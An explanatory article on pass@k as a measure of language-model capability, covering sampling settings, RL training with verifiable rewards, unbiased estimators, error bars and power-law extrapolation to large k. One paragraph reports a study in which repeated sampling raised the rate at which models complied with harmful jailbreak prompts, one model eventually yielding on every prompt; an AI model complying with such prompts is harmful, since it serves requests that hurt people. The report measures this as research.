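# Why pass@k Can Mislead: Sampling Budgets, Very Large k and What Reinforcement Learning Can Improve

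## What pass@k measures and why it is used to judge RL training

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers sampled independently from a language model is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while under pass@100 a problem is solved if at least one of a hundred attempts is correct. Developers use the metric to report what models can do in mathematics and programming. Researchers also use it to debate the effects of reinforcement learning (RL), which here means training that rewards a model for correct answers. They want to know whether RL lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

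### How a model produces different answers, and what marks them

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. It then repeats the process with the longer text. Each complete run is called a sample. Because the draws are random, two samples from the same prompt can differ at any token, and an early difference, such as a different substitution in an algebra problem, can lead to a different final answer.

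Two settings control the randomness. The first is temperature, a number t that divides the tokens' scores before the model converts them to probabilities, so a token with score u gets a probability proportional to exp(u/t). If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being picked at t = 1 and an 84% chance at t = 0.6. As t approaches zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token almost every time, so all samples come out nearly the same and extra attempts add almost nothing.

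The other setting is top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after finding that unrestricted sampling from the language model GPT-2 drifted into incoherence. The procedure keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to one. (The p in "top-p" is that threshold and is unrelated to the success rate p defined below.) With a threshold of 0.95 and four candidates at 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%, the first three stay and the fourth becomes impossible. If every correct solution needs the fourth token at that point, the model will never produce a correct solution, however many samples are drawn.

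A program called a verifier then marks each sample right or wrong. For code, the verifier runs unit tests, which check that a program returns the expected output for given inputs. For mathematics, it usually extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with the known one, so a flawed argument that ends in the right answer passes. Scores also depend on how the answer is extracted. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, found that some scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by up to 10 points for the same models when the evaluation looked for answers in three formats instead of one.

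### From success rate to pass@k

The success rate, p, is the probability that one sample from a given model solves a given problem. It may change if the prompt, temperature, truncation or verifier changes.

If each sample solves a problem with probability p, and the samples are independent, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k for a benchmark is the average of this probability over its problems. If p = 0.1, the probability of at least one success is 65% with ten samples (1 − 0.9^10 = 0.651) and above 99% with fifty.

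Pass@k comes from code generation. Researchers had often judged generated programs by how closely their text matched a reference solution, which works badly because very different programs can do the same job. Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 to score programs by whether they ran correctly, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) brought it into wide use. That paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote Python, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples.

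Three of those problems show where such a gain comes from. Chen and colleagues give Codex's success rate on each, and the formula does the rest:

| Task | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every element of a list (p = 0.9) | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions (p = 0.17) | 17% | 84% | about 100% |
| Decode a string scrambled in groups of three (p = 0.005) | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
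| Average, which is pass@k for the set | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Pass@k has to be calculated for each task before averaging. Putting the mean success rate, 36%, into the formula would give 99% at k = 10 instead of the correct 63%. Ten attempts are more than the first task needs, but they still leave the third unsolved 95% of the time. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different pass@k curves. A model that always solves half of a benchmark and never solves the other half stays at 50% for every k. A model with p = 0.5 on every problem also starts at 50% but reaches 99.9% at k = 10.

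The best sampling temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 the highest pass@100. Higher temperatures make the samples more varied, which helps when only one of many has to be right. Pass@k figures are therefore hard to compare when their temperatures aren't reported.

Pass@k also assumes that something can pick out the correct sample. On HumanEval the unit tests do this, but a programmer who asks for a completion often has no tests. Chen and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% with a hundred samples and the tests to choose among them. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token,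 it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from repeated sampling depended on having a verifier.

### What one step of RL training does

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier supplies the reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The base model is the model before the RL training under study. It may have had only pre-training on general text, or other fine-tuning as well.

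*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training loop. The training program takes a batch of problems and samples N complete attempts, called rollouts, at each one. The verifier marks every rollout. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token sequences in successful rollouts more probable and those in failed rollouts less probable, and the next step samples from the updated model. Training includes no worked solutions. The model learns only from its own rollouts, so training cannot reward a correct method that never appears in them.

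*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pre-trained model. Each step used 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for 512 rollouts in all, sampled at temperature 1. Each rollout could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to 65,536. Over 10,400 steps, the model's pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

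The run used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO builds on an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, which judges whether a reward was better or worse than expected by training a second model to predict it. This second model is typically about as large as the one being trained. GRPO instead compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

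Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, it scores +2.65, so a rarer success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward signal in that step.

### Why pass@k entered the argument about RL

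RLVR trains a model to increase its average reward, which is its average success rate, or pass@1. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) explains that, in general, methods that reward each sample separately optimize pass@1, regardless of how well the samples do as a set. Pass@1 is therefore expected to rise after training, but the rise alone doesn't show where the improvement came from.

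Suppose training raises p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, from 0.1 to 0.6 on one problem and from zero to 0.1 on another. On the first problem, pass@1 rises by 50 points, but pass@100 barely changes because it was already above 99.9%. On the second, pass@1 rises by only 10 points and pass@100 by almost 100. A large k nearly hides the first kind of improvement and magnifies the second, so researchers use it when they want to know whether a model can solve *more* problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the metric for this reason in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, arguing that average scores can underestimate a model that would solve a hard problem if it had more tries.

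The observation behind the argument predates the term RLVR, which *Tulu 3* introduced. *DeepSeekMath* compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training on two mathematics benchmarks. RL improved the accuracy of a majority vote over K samples but did not improve pass@K. The paper suggested that training had raised the probability of correct answers the model was already likely to produce, without adding to its fundamental capabilities. The comparison covered only one instruction-tuned model, and the RL training questions came from its earlier fine-tuning data, so it could not show whether the result holds for RL in general.

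### Attempts in evaluation and attempts in training

Two budgets of attempts are easy to confuse. One is k, the number of attempts the metric allows when someone evaluates or uses the model. The other is the rollout budget, which limits the number of attempts per problem in each training step (N), the total over the training run, and the length of each attempt.

An evaluation can draw many samples per problem because it runs only once, on a benchmark that may have just a few dozen or a few hundred problems. Training, unlike evaluation, uses its samples, called rollouts, to update the model, and it has to generate new ones at every step for thousands of problems. Li and colleagues put the typical number at about 8 per problem. They explain that a model generates text one token at a time, so long solutions take hours of computing and a great deal of memory. *DeepSeekMath* was able to use 64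 rollouts per question, with each capped at 1,024 tokens.

The training and evaluation budgets often differ in their sampling settings too. *DeepSeek-R1* used 64 samples per AIME question for evaluation, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, but its training rollouts used temperature 1 in the first stage of RL and 0.7 in the second. The finished R1 model scored 79.8% at pass@1 on the 2024 AIME and 90.0% at pass@64. In an experiment comparing RL algorithms, Yue and colleagues trained with 8 rollouts per prompt and evaluated at k = 256.

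A gap of that size matters for hard problems. At a success rate of 0.005, Codex's figure on the string-decoding task, an evaluation with 256 attempts has a 72% chance of finding a correct answer, so the problem will probably count as solvable. A training group of eight attempts has a 4% chance of containing a success, so the problem would have to come up about 25 times on average, at an unchanged success rate, before GRPO had a success to reinforce. Few runs return to a problem that often. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps made 1.6 passes through its questions, or roughly 26 rollouts per question on average.

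When k is large, base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions, and in Yue and colleagues' experiments the base models usually overtook them. People disagree about what this shows. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from one such result that RL sharpens a model without expanding what it can solve, whereas *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

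## Estimating pass@k from a finite number of samples

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k depends on the success rate p, which nobody knows exactly for a real model and problem, so evaluators have to draw samples and count the correct ones. The crudest method is to draw exactly k samples per problem and record whether any of them succeeded. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a study of how supervised fine-tuning affects later RL training, notes that this method has high variance, meaning a rerun could easily produce a different score. Its evaluations use more than k samples per problem, with 20 during training and 128 in the full evaluations.

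### The standard estimator

Chen and colleagues popularized the standard procedure in the Codex paper. The evaluator draws n samples per problem, with n at least k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over its problems.

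C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k samples from the n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures. The estimate is therefore the share of groups with at least one success. For example, if one of four samples is correct and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs include the correct sample, so the estimate is 50%.

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true value. Walder and Karkhanis use an average over groups of k samples to prove that this estimator is unbiased. Each group, chosen without looking at the results, scores 1 if it contains a success and 0 if it doesn't. Its members are k independent attempts, so its expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k. The estimate is the average score over all C(n, k) groups, so its expected value is also pass@k. This holds even though the groups overlap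 and their scores are not independent, because the expected value of an average is always the average of the expected values.

Computing the two counts directly can fail, because they become enormous. C(2048, 1024) is about 10^615, and ordinary floating-point numbers stop near 10^308. Cancelling the common factors leaves a short product:

1 − (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

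The product has c factors, all between 0 and 1 when n − c is at least k. For n = 200, c = 3 and k = 100, the product is (98/198) × (99/199) × (100/200) = 0.123, so the estimate is 87.7%.

*HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware-design code, gives this calculation as a three-line function. The function first checks whether n − c is smaller than k and, if so, returns 1. This is correct when n is at least k, because every group of k samples must then include a correct one. But with k = 16 and only eight samples, the function returns 1 even if none of them is correct. Code calling it should reject any k above n.

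When k equals n, there is only one group of k samples, and the estimate is 1 if c is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. *SALT* (2026), a paper on RL methods that compare rollouts in groups, reports pass@8 from n = 8 and averages five validation runs to reduce noise. Pooling the five runs into n = 40 would make better use of the same samples, because the estimate would count every group of eight instead of only five. For a problem with p = 0.1, pooling cuts the variance by 28%.

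### Why the plug-in formula comes out too low

Substituting c/n for p in the formula gives a simpler but biased estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For n = 200 and c = 3, this plug-in estimate is 14.0% at k = 10, close to the unbiased estimate of 14.3%. At k = 100, the plug-in estimate is 77.9% and the unbiased estimate is 87.7%.

The plug-in estimate is biased downward because 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p, rising steeply at first and then flattening. If c/n falls below p, the estimate drops by more than it would rise if c/n were above p by the same amount. Errors in c/n average out to zero, so these larger drops make the estimate too low on average.

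The plug-in formula describes drawing k times from the n results and putting each one back after drawing it, so the same failure can come up twice. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that reusing an old result is not the same as making a fresh attempt. In the example with four samples, the plug-in estimate is 44% instead of 50% because some pairs are one failure drawn twice.

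It may seem odd that the unbiased estimate is 87.7% when a success rate of exactly 3/200 would give a true pass@100 of 77.9%. But unbiasedness concerns the average over all the counts that might have occurred. If p really is 0.015, three successes is only the most likely count among several:

| Correct samples out of 200 | Chance of this count | Unbiased estimate of pass@100 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
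| 0 | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 50.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 75.1% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 87.7% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 16.9% | 93.9% | 86.7% |
| 5 or more | 18.3% | 97.0% or more | 92.0% or more |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 77.9% | 69.6% |

On average, the unbiased estimates equal the true value, while the plug-in estimates are 8.3 points too low. At k = 10 the shortfall would be only 0.3 points, so the plug-in estimates have little bias when n is far larger than k.

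*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method that adds partial solutions to hard training problems, rejects the plug-in formula for a different reason, its "excessive variance". In the example above, however, the two estimators have almost the same variance. Each has a standard error (the square root of the variance) of about 23.5 points, which indicates how far an estimate typically lies from its own average. Bias is the more serious fault because it doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows. With 500 problems like this one, the random error in the average would fall to about one point, but the plug-in estimate would still be 8.3 points too low.

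A biased estimate can still be useful in training. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) examines training that optimizes pass@K directly, where the size of an update depends on the estimated chance that K − 1 other attempts all fail. The unbiased estimate of that chance is zero when a group has fewer than K − 1 failures, so learning on the problem can stop too early. The biased plug-in estimate stays above zero as long as any attempt in the group fails.

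### No unbiased estimate with fewer than k samples

If n is smaller than k, no formula can give an unbiased estimate of pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis derive this from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov.

Suppose an estimator assigns the value g(c) to each possible count c. Its expected value is the sum of g(c) × C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c) over all counts from 0 to n. Whatever values g takes, this sum is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k. For the estimator to be unbiased, the two polynomials would have to be equal for every p between 0 and 1. Polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical and so have the same degree, which means no unbiased estimator exists when k is greater than n.

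With one sample, an estimator of pass@2 returns g(0) if the sample fails and g(1) if it passes. If the success rate is p, the estimator's expected value is g(0)(1 − p) + g(1)p. This is linear in p, but pass@2 is 2p − p², so the two are equal for at most two values of p. More generally, when k exceeds the number of samples, any estimate of pass@k depends on an assumption about the success rates as well as on the data.

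### How much the estimate varies

Milletarì and Kundu obtain the exact variance from the overlaps between groups. Pick two groups of k samples at random and let r be the number of samples they share. Together they contain 2k − r different samples, so the chance that both groups fail completely is (1 − p)^(2k − r). For two groups with nothing in common, it would be (1 − p)^(2k). The difference between these probabilities is the covariance of the two scores, and averaging it over all pairs of groups gives the variance of the estimate:

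variance = the sum over r from 1 to k of [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

The first bracket is the probability that two random groups share exactly r samples. More samples mean less overlap, and so a smaller variance.

A simpler approximation of the variance of the pass@k estimate is k²p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)/n. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) derive it in *MaP*, a method for steadier evaluation during pre-training. The observed rate c/n has variance p(1 − p)/n. The slope of pass@k as a function of p is k(1 − p)^(k − 1), so a small error in p changes pass@k by about that many times as much. Multiplying the variance of c/n by the square of the slope gives the formula.

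The approximation works well when n is much larger than k, but it increasingly understates the standard error as k approaches n. With n = 200 and p = 0.015, the approximation and the exact formula both give a standard error of 7.5 points at k = 10. At k = 100, the approximation gives 19.3 points, while the exact formula gives 23.5.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the formula that pass@k is far less noisy than a single attempt. That is true for problems the model usually solves, where (1 − p)^(2k − 1) is tiny, but it can be badly wrong for hard ones. For p = 0.05 and 16 samples, the number they drew for generative tasks, the standard error of pass@16 is about 50 points, compared with 5 points for pass@1 from the same samples. In their experiments, scores on four mathematics and coding benchmarks rose more steadily during training under pass@16 than under pass@1, but this can happen even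 when the estimates for a benchmark's hardest problems are very noisy.

### Are two to four times k samples enough?

*QuestA* sets n to at least 2k. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, a study of language models that can fill in tokens in any order, recommend between 2k and 4k. They looked for the success rate that makes the variance as large as possible and then supposed that every problem in the benchmark had that rate. The exact variance formula gives these worst-case standard errors, in percentage points, when k is large:

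| Samples per problem | One problem | 30 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = k | 50 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| n = 2k | 32 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| n = 4k | 22 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| n = 8k | 15 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. Fang and colleagues report a worst-case margin of ±7.9 points for the 30 problems of one year's AIME, with n = 128 and k = 32. For MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the margin is ±2.9 points with n = 32 and k = 16.

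Real benchmarks have less sampling error than this, since the worst case requires every problem to have a pass@k of roughly 40% to 50%. Problems the model always or never solves add no sampling error. If 10 of the 30 AIME problems were at the worst-case rate and the other 20 added none, the standard error at n = 4k would be 2.3 points instead of 4.0.

The advice is reasonable for benchmarks with several hundred problems, but it is too lax for AIME if the claimed difference between two models is only a few points. It also has to apply to the largest k in a graph. Evaluators usually compute the whole pass@k curve from one set of samples, so an evaluation with n = 128 has four samples per allowed attempt at k = 32 but only one at k = 128. This makes the right-hand end of the curve the least reliable. Neighbouring points also share the same samples, so a gap that persists from k = 64 to k = 128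 has not been independently confirmed at each point.

Doubling n nearly doubles the cost. Wang and colleagues estimate the cost from typical prices, under which a provider charges a tenth as much for a prompt it has already processed but full price for all output tokens. With their figures, 16 samples cost 11.5 times as much as one, and going from 64 to 128 almost exactly doubles the cost. The prompt discount saves an even smaller share of the cost when problems are short and solutions are long.

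### The number of problems

Sampling error is the only error that matters for measuring how a model performs on these exact 30 problems. But evaluators usually want to know how well the model solves competition problems of this kind. A different set of 30 would have given a different score, even if the evaluator knew the model's success rate on every problem exactly.

Milletarì and Kundu combine both errors in one formula. If the M problems are independent draws from a larger pool, the variance of the benchmark score is

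(variance of true pass@k between problems + average sampling variance per problem) / M

Drawing more samples reduces only the second term in the numerator. Adding problems reduces the whole expression.

The total standard error is easy to calculate when k = n, because every problem then scores either 0 or 1. If the average pass@k in the pool is m, the standard error with 30 problems is the square root of m(1 − m)/30. That is 9.1 points at m = 50%, 7.3 at 80% and 5.5 at 90%. If the model always solves half the problems in the pool and never solves the other half, the error stays at 9.1 points however many samples the evaluator draws per problem.

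A common mistake is to treat every attempt as independent evidence about the task pool. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct calculation gave 7.3. Even with unlimited attempts at 20 such tasks, the standard error would be about 6.5 points.

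The formula assumes that the problems were drawn at random from the pool, which is doubtful for a competition whose organizers choose problems to cover certain topics and difficulties. More attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that the usual margin, about two standard errors on either side, can be too narrow when there are few problems.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

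Comparing two models on the same problems removes much of the error from the choice of problems. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard problems, both scores fall, and the difference between them may barely change. In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts one model's estimate from the other's on each problem, then averages the differences. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of problems.

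Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after RL fine-tuning on a benchmark of business tasks. On 104 booking tasks, its average success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If the two scores were treated as independent, the 9.3-point gain would have a standard error of 4.8 points, making it just under two standard errors. Pairing the two models' results on each task reduces the standard error to 1.1 points, making the gain more than eight standard errors. Across the whole benchmark, the 95% intervals for the difference in pass@5 and pass@20 both included zero, so the evaluation didn't detect a difference at those values of k, but this doesn't show that the models are equal.

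Bootstrapping gives an interval for the difference without a variance formula:

1. Draw M problems at random from the M in the benchmark, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep both models' estimates for each drawn problem together, and compute the average difference.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

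Each problem's estimate already includes its sampling error, so resampling the problems accounts for both the limited number of attempts and the choice of problems. Resampling the attempts within each problem as well would bring back the plug-in bias, because the resampled attempts behave as if p were exactly c/n. With n = 200, c = 3 and k = 100, the unbiased formula would average 77.9% over the resamples, compared with 87.7% on the original attempts. The bootstrap also can't make up for a very small benchmark, because resampling 30 problems can't account for kinds of problem that they don't include.

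### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the success rate might be before sampling, and updates it with the observed counts. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian evaluation method, Bayes@N. Milletarì and Kundu describe it as an alternative to ranking models by pass@k that gives intervals for the underlying success rates.

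The same approach can produce an interval for pass@k itself. If the prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after three successes in 200 samples there is a 95% probability that p lies between about 0.5% and 4.3%. Putting the unrounded endpoints into 1 − (1 − p)^100 gives an interval for pass@100 of 42% to 99%. The posterior mean of pass@100 is 80%. The unbiased estimate for this single problem is 87.7%, which would not show the width of that interval if reported alone.

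The drawback is that the choice of prior can greatly change the estimate for hard problems. If none of the 200 samples is correct, the uniform prior gives an average pass@100 of 33%. Another standard prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, gives 18%, and the unbiased estimate is zero. For a benchmark full of unsolved problems, the choice of prior could therefore change the score by more than the difference between two models. *Don't Pass@k* itself warns that people could pick priors to exaggerate performance, and asks users to document the prior and report the interval.

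### What to fix and report

None of these calculations can correct for a change in the conditions of the test, so a comparison should hold the settings fixed or explain why they differ. A usable report states the following:

| Setting | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Problems and their number | They limit how far the result generalizes. |
| n and k | Their ratio largely determines the sampling error. An n below k rules out an unbiased estimate. |
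| Temperature, top-p, prompt and verifier | A change in any of them can change p. |
| Length limit | An attempt that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as a failure. |
| Estimator and error bars | Readers need to know whether the interval covers sampling error alone or the choice of problems too. |

*QuestA* specifies 32 samples per problem at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. The limit on answer length is easy to overlook. Fang and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens when they tested the model LLaDA on MATH500, so a correct method that needed 200 tokens would have scored zero at any k.

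Publishing n and c for every problem also helps, because anyone can then recompute pass@k for each k up to n, pair the results with another model's, and bootstrap the difference without generating new samples.

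## Extending a pass@k curve beyond the samples drawn

The standard estimator only works for k up to n, the number of samples drawn per problem, so anyone who wants pass@10,000 from a few hundred samples has to extrapolate. The result depends mainly on the hardest problems, including those the model never solved during the evaluation.

### What zero successes rule out

If all n samples fail, the observed success rate is zero, but the true rate p may be higher. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

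1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n samples fail, the 95% upper bound on the per-sample success rate p is roughly 3/n, which is 1.2% after 256 failures, 0.29% after 1,024 and 0.03% after 10,000. With any higher p, at least one of the n samples would have succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Success rates far below the bound still matter at larger k. If p = 0.0005, there is a 60% chance that 1,024 attempts all fail, but a 99.3% chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds. A problem unsolved after 1,024 attempts may therefore be almost certain to be solved within 10,000, or it may be impossible for the model, and we can't tell which from the 1,024 failures.

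*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same calculation to rare failures that an evaluation misses but that occur in deployment. In the notation used here, the probability of no successes in n samples followed by at least one in k new samples is (1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^k]. This probability is high when p is well below 1/n but not much below 1/k.

The upper bound applies to one problem chosen in advance. Among 100 problems with p = 0.3%, about five would still be unsolved after 1,024 attempts, and the bound would be wrong for each of them. An evaluator who wants a bound that holds for all 30 AIME problems at once can replace 0.05 with 0.05/30, which raises the bound after 1,024 failures to 0.62%.

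### Why the average can follow a power law

In a 2024 study called *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues sampled language models up to 10,000 times per problem and found a regular pattern. The negative logarithm of pass@k fell roughly as a power of k:

−log(pass@k) ≈ A × k^(−a)

The constants A and a depend on the model and the benchmark. When failures are rare, the left-hand side nearly equals the failure rate, 1 − pass@k.

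Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that the power law is puzzling because the failure rate on any single problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. They confirmed this on individual problems in the same data. The power law appears only in the average, and it comes from how success rates are distributed across problems.

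After k attempts, a model has probably solved most problems whose per-attempt success rate p is well above 1/k, and few whose p is well below it. The average failure rate is therefore close to the share of problems with p below about 1/k. If that share shrinks by the same factor every time k grows tenfold, the average failure rate follows a power law in k.

The Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, makes this exact. Its density is p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b), where a and b are positive shape parameters and B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability one. To get the mean failure rate, multiply the density by (1 − p)^k and integrate over p. The multiplication only adds k to the second exponent, so the result is

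mean failure rate = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. For large k, the last ratio approaches k^(−a), so the mean failure rate is approximately a constant times k^(−a). The exponent a depends only on how many problems have p near zero, while b affects the constant. If a = b = 1, every success rate is equally likely and the mean failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1).

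Two benchmarks with the same pass@1 can differ greatly at larger k. Beta distributions with (a, b) = (1, 9) and (0.1, 0.9) both have a mean of 10%, but pass@100 is 92% for the first and 41% for the second, which has many more problems with tiny success rates. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) expresses the difference as a correlation between attempts at the same problem. A higher correlation means that a second attempt more often has the same result as the first. The correlation equals 1/(a + b + 1), which is 0.09 for the first distribution and 0.5 for the second.

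Schaeffer and colleagues prove that any distribution whose density behaves like p^(a−1) near zero, not just the Beta distribution, gives a power law with exponent a. They also prove the converse under mild conditions.

Their fits cover Pythia, a family of older open models, on 128 MATH problems. The exponents for the seven models rise steadily with size, from 0.194 to 0.370. The table gives three of them, with pass@k values calculated from the fitted formula:

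| Model | Exponent a | Fitted pass@100 | Fitted pass@10,000 | Extra attempts needed to halve −log(pass@k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.194 | 4% | 26% | 36 times as many |
| Pythia 1B | 0.315 | 28% | 74% | 9 times as many |
| Pythia 12B | 0.370 | 47% | 87% | 6.5 times as many |

An exception supports this explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested repeated attempts to jailbreak models, or get them to comply with harmful requests, using 159 prompts. Six of the seven models followed power laws, but the attack success rate for Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every prompt had worked on that model within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the rise in its average success rate.

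A problem solved with probability p per attempt takes 1/p attempts on average. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on using a fixed budget of attempts, shows that the mean of 1/p over problems is infinite when the exponent is below 1, as it is in all these fits. A real benchmark has finitely many problems, so its mean is finite if every p is above zero, but a few hard problems can account for most of it. With 99 problems at p = 0.1 and one at p = 0.0001, the mean is about 110 attempts, and the hard problem contributes 100 of them.

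A real benchmark also can't follow a power law forever. It has a limited number of problems, so at large enough k, nearly all of the remaining failure rate on solvable problems comes from the hardest one, and it falls exponentially. If the model has no chance of solving some problems (p = 0), the curve levels off below 100%. A Beta distribution gives no weight to exactly zero, so a forecast based on it always approaches 100%, even if the model can't solve every problem.

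### Why extrapolation is fragile

Suppose a model has p = 0.1 on half the problems in each of two benchmarks, A and B. On the other half, it has p = 0 in A and p = 0.0001 in B.

| k | Pass@k on A | Pass@k on B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 81.6% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | nearly 100% |

Suppose each benchmark has 100 problems and the evaluator draws 100 samples per problem. There is a 61% chance that all 5,000 samples on the hard half of B fail. The data would then look just like data from A, and no method could distinguish the two curves.

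A much larger benchmark would separate A from B, because some of the hard problems in B would produce a success. But Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that adding problems is not enough in general. With one sample per problem, half the samples succeed on average whether p = 0.5 on every problem or p = 1 on half the problems and 0 on the rest. Even a million problems with one sample each would not distinguish these two cases, although pass@2 is 75% in the first and 50% in the second.

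The same thing happens with larger n. The success counts can determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n across the benchmark, but pass@k depends on powers up to p^k. For n = 64, Singh and Singh construct two distributions of success rates that produce identical counts. The failure rate falls as 1/(k + 1) under one and eventually exponentially under the other, so 64 samples per problem aren't enough to establish that a power law continues.

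This applies to evaluators who treat the problems as draws from a larger pool and use only the overall distribution of counts. Singh and Singh also note exceptions where the counts do determine the whole curve.

To measure the uncertainty in practice, they used Brown and colleagues' public data, with 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models. They calculated the counts that 16 or 64 samples per problem would give on an unlimited supply of similar problems, then found every value of pass@1,000 consistent with those counts:

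| Problems and model | Pass@1,000 from the full data | Range consistent with n = 16 | Range consistent with n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, 70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to nearly 100% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests (competitive programming), 70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

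Sixteen samples leave a wide range on three of the four, while 64 samples nearly determine the value. These ranges omit the sampling error that comes from a real benchmark's limited number of problems. Singh and Singh also give a conservative interval that includes this error and is based only on the share of problems with no successes. In simulations of the first row with 128 problems and n = 16, this interval typically ran from 58% to nearly 100% for pass@1,000.

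Problems with a per-sample success rate p between about 1/k and 1/n are a warning sign, because they often go unsolved in the evaluation's n samples, but many would be solved within the target k. Their number alone doesn't determine the uncertainty. When Singh and Singh kept a set of hard problems fixed and changed only the easy ones, the relative width of the range at n = 16 varied by a factor of 28.

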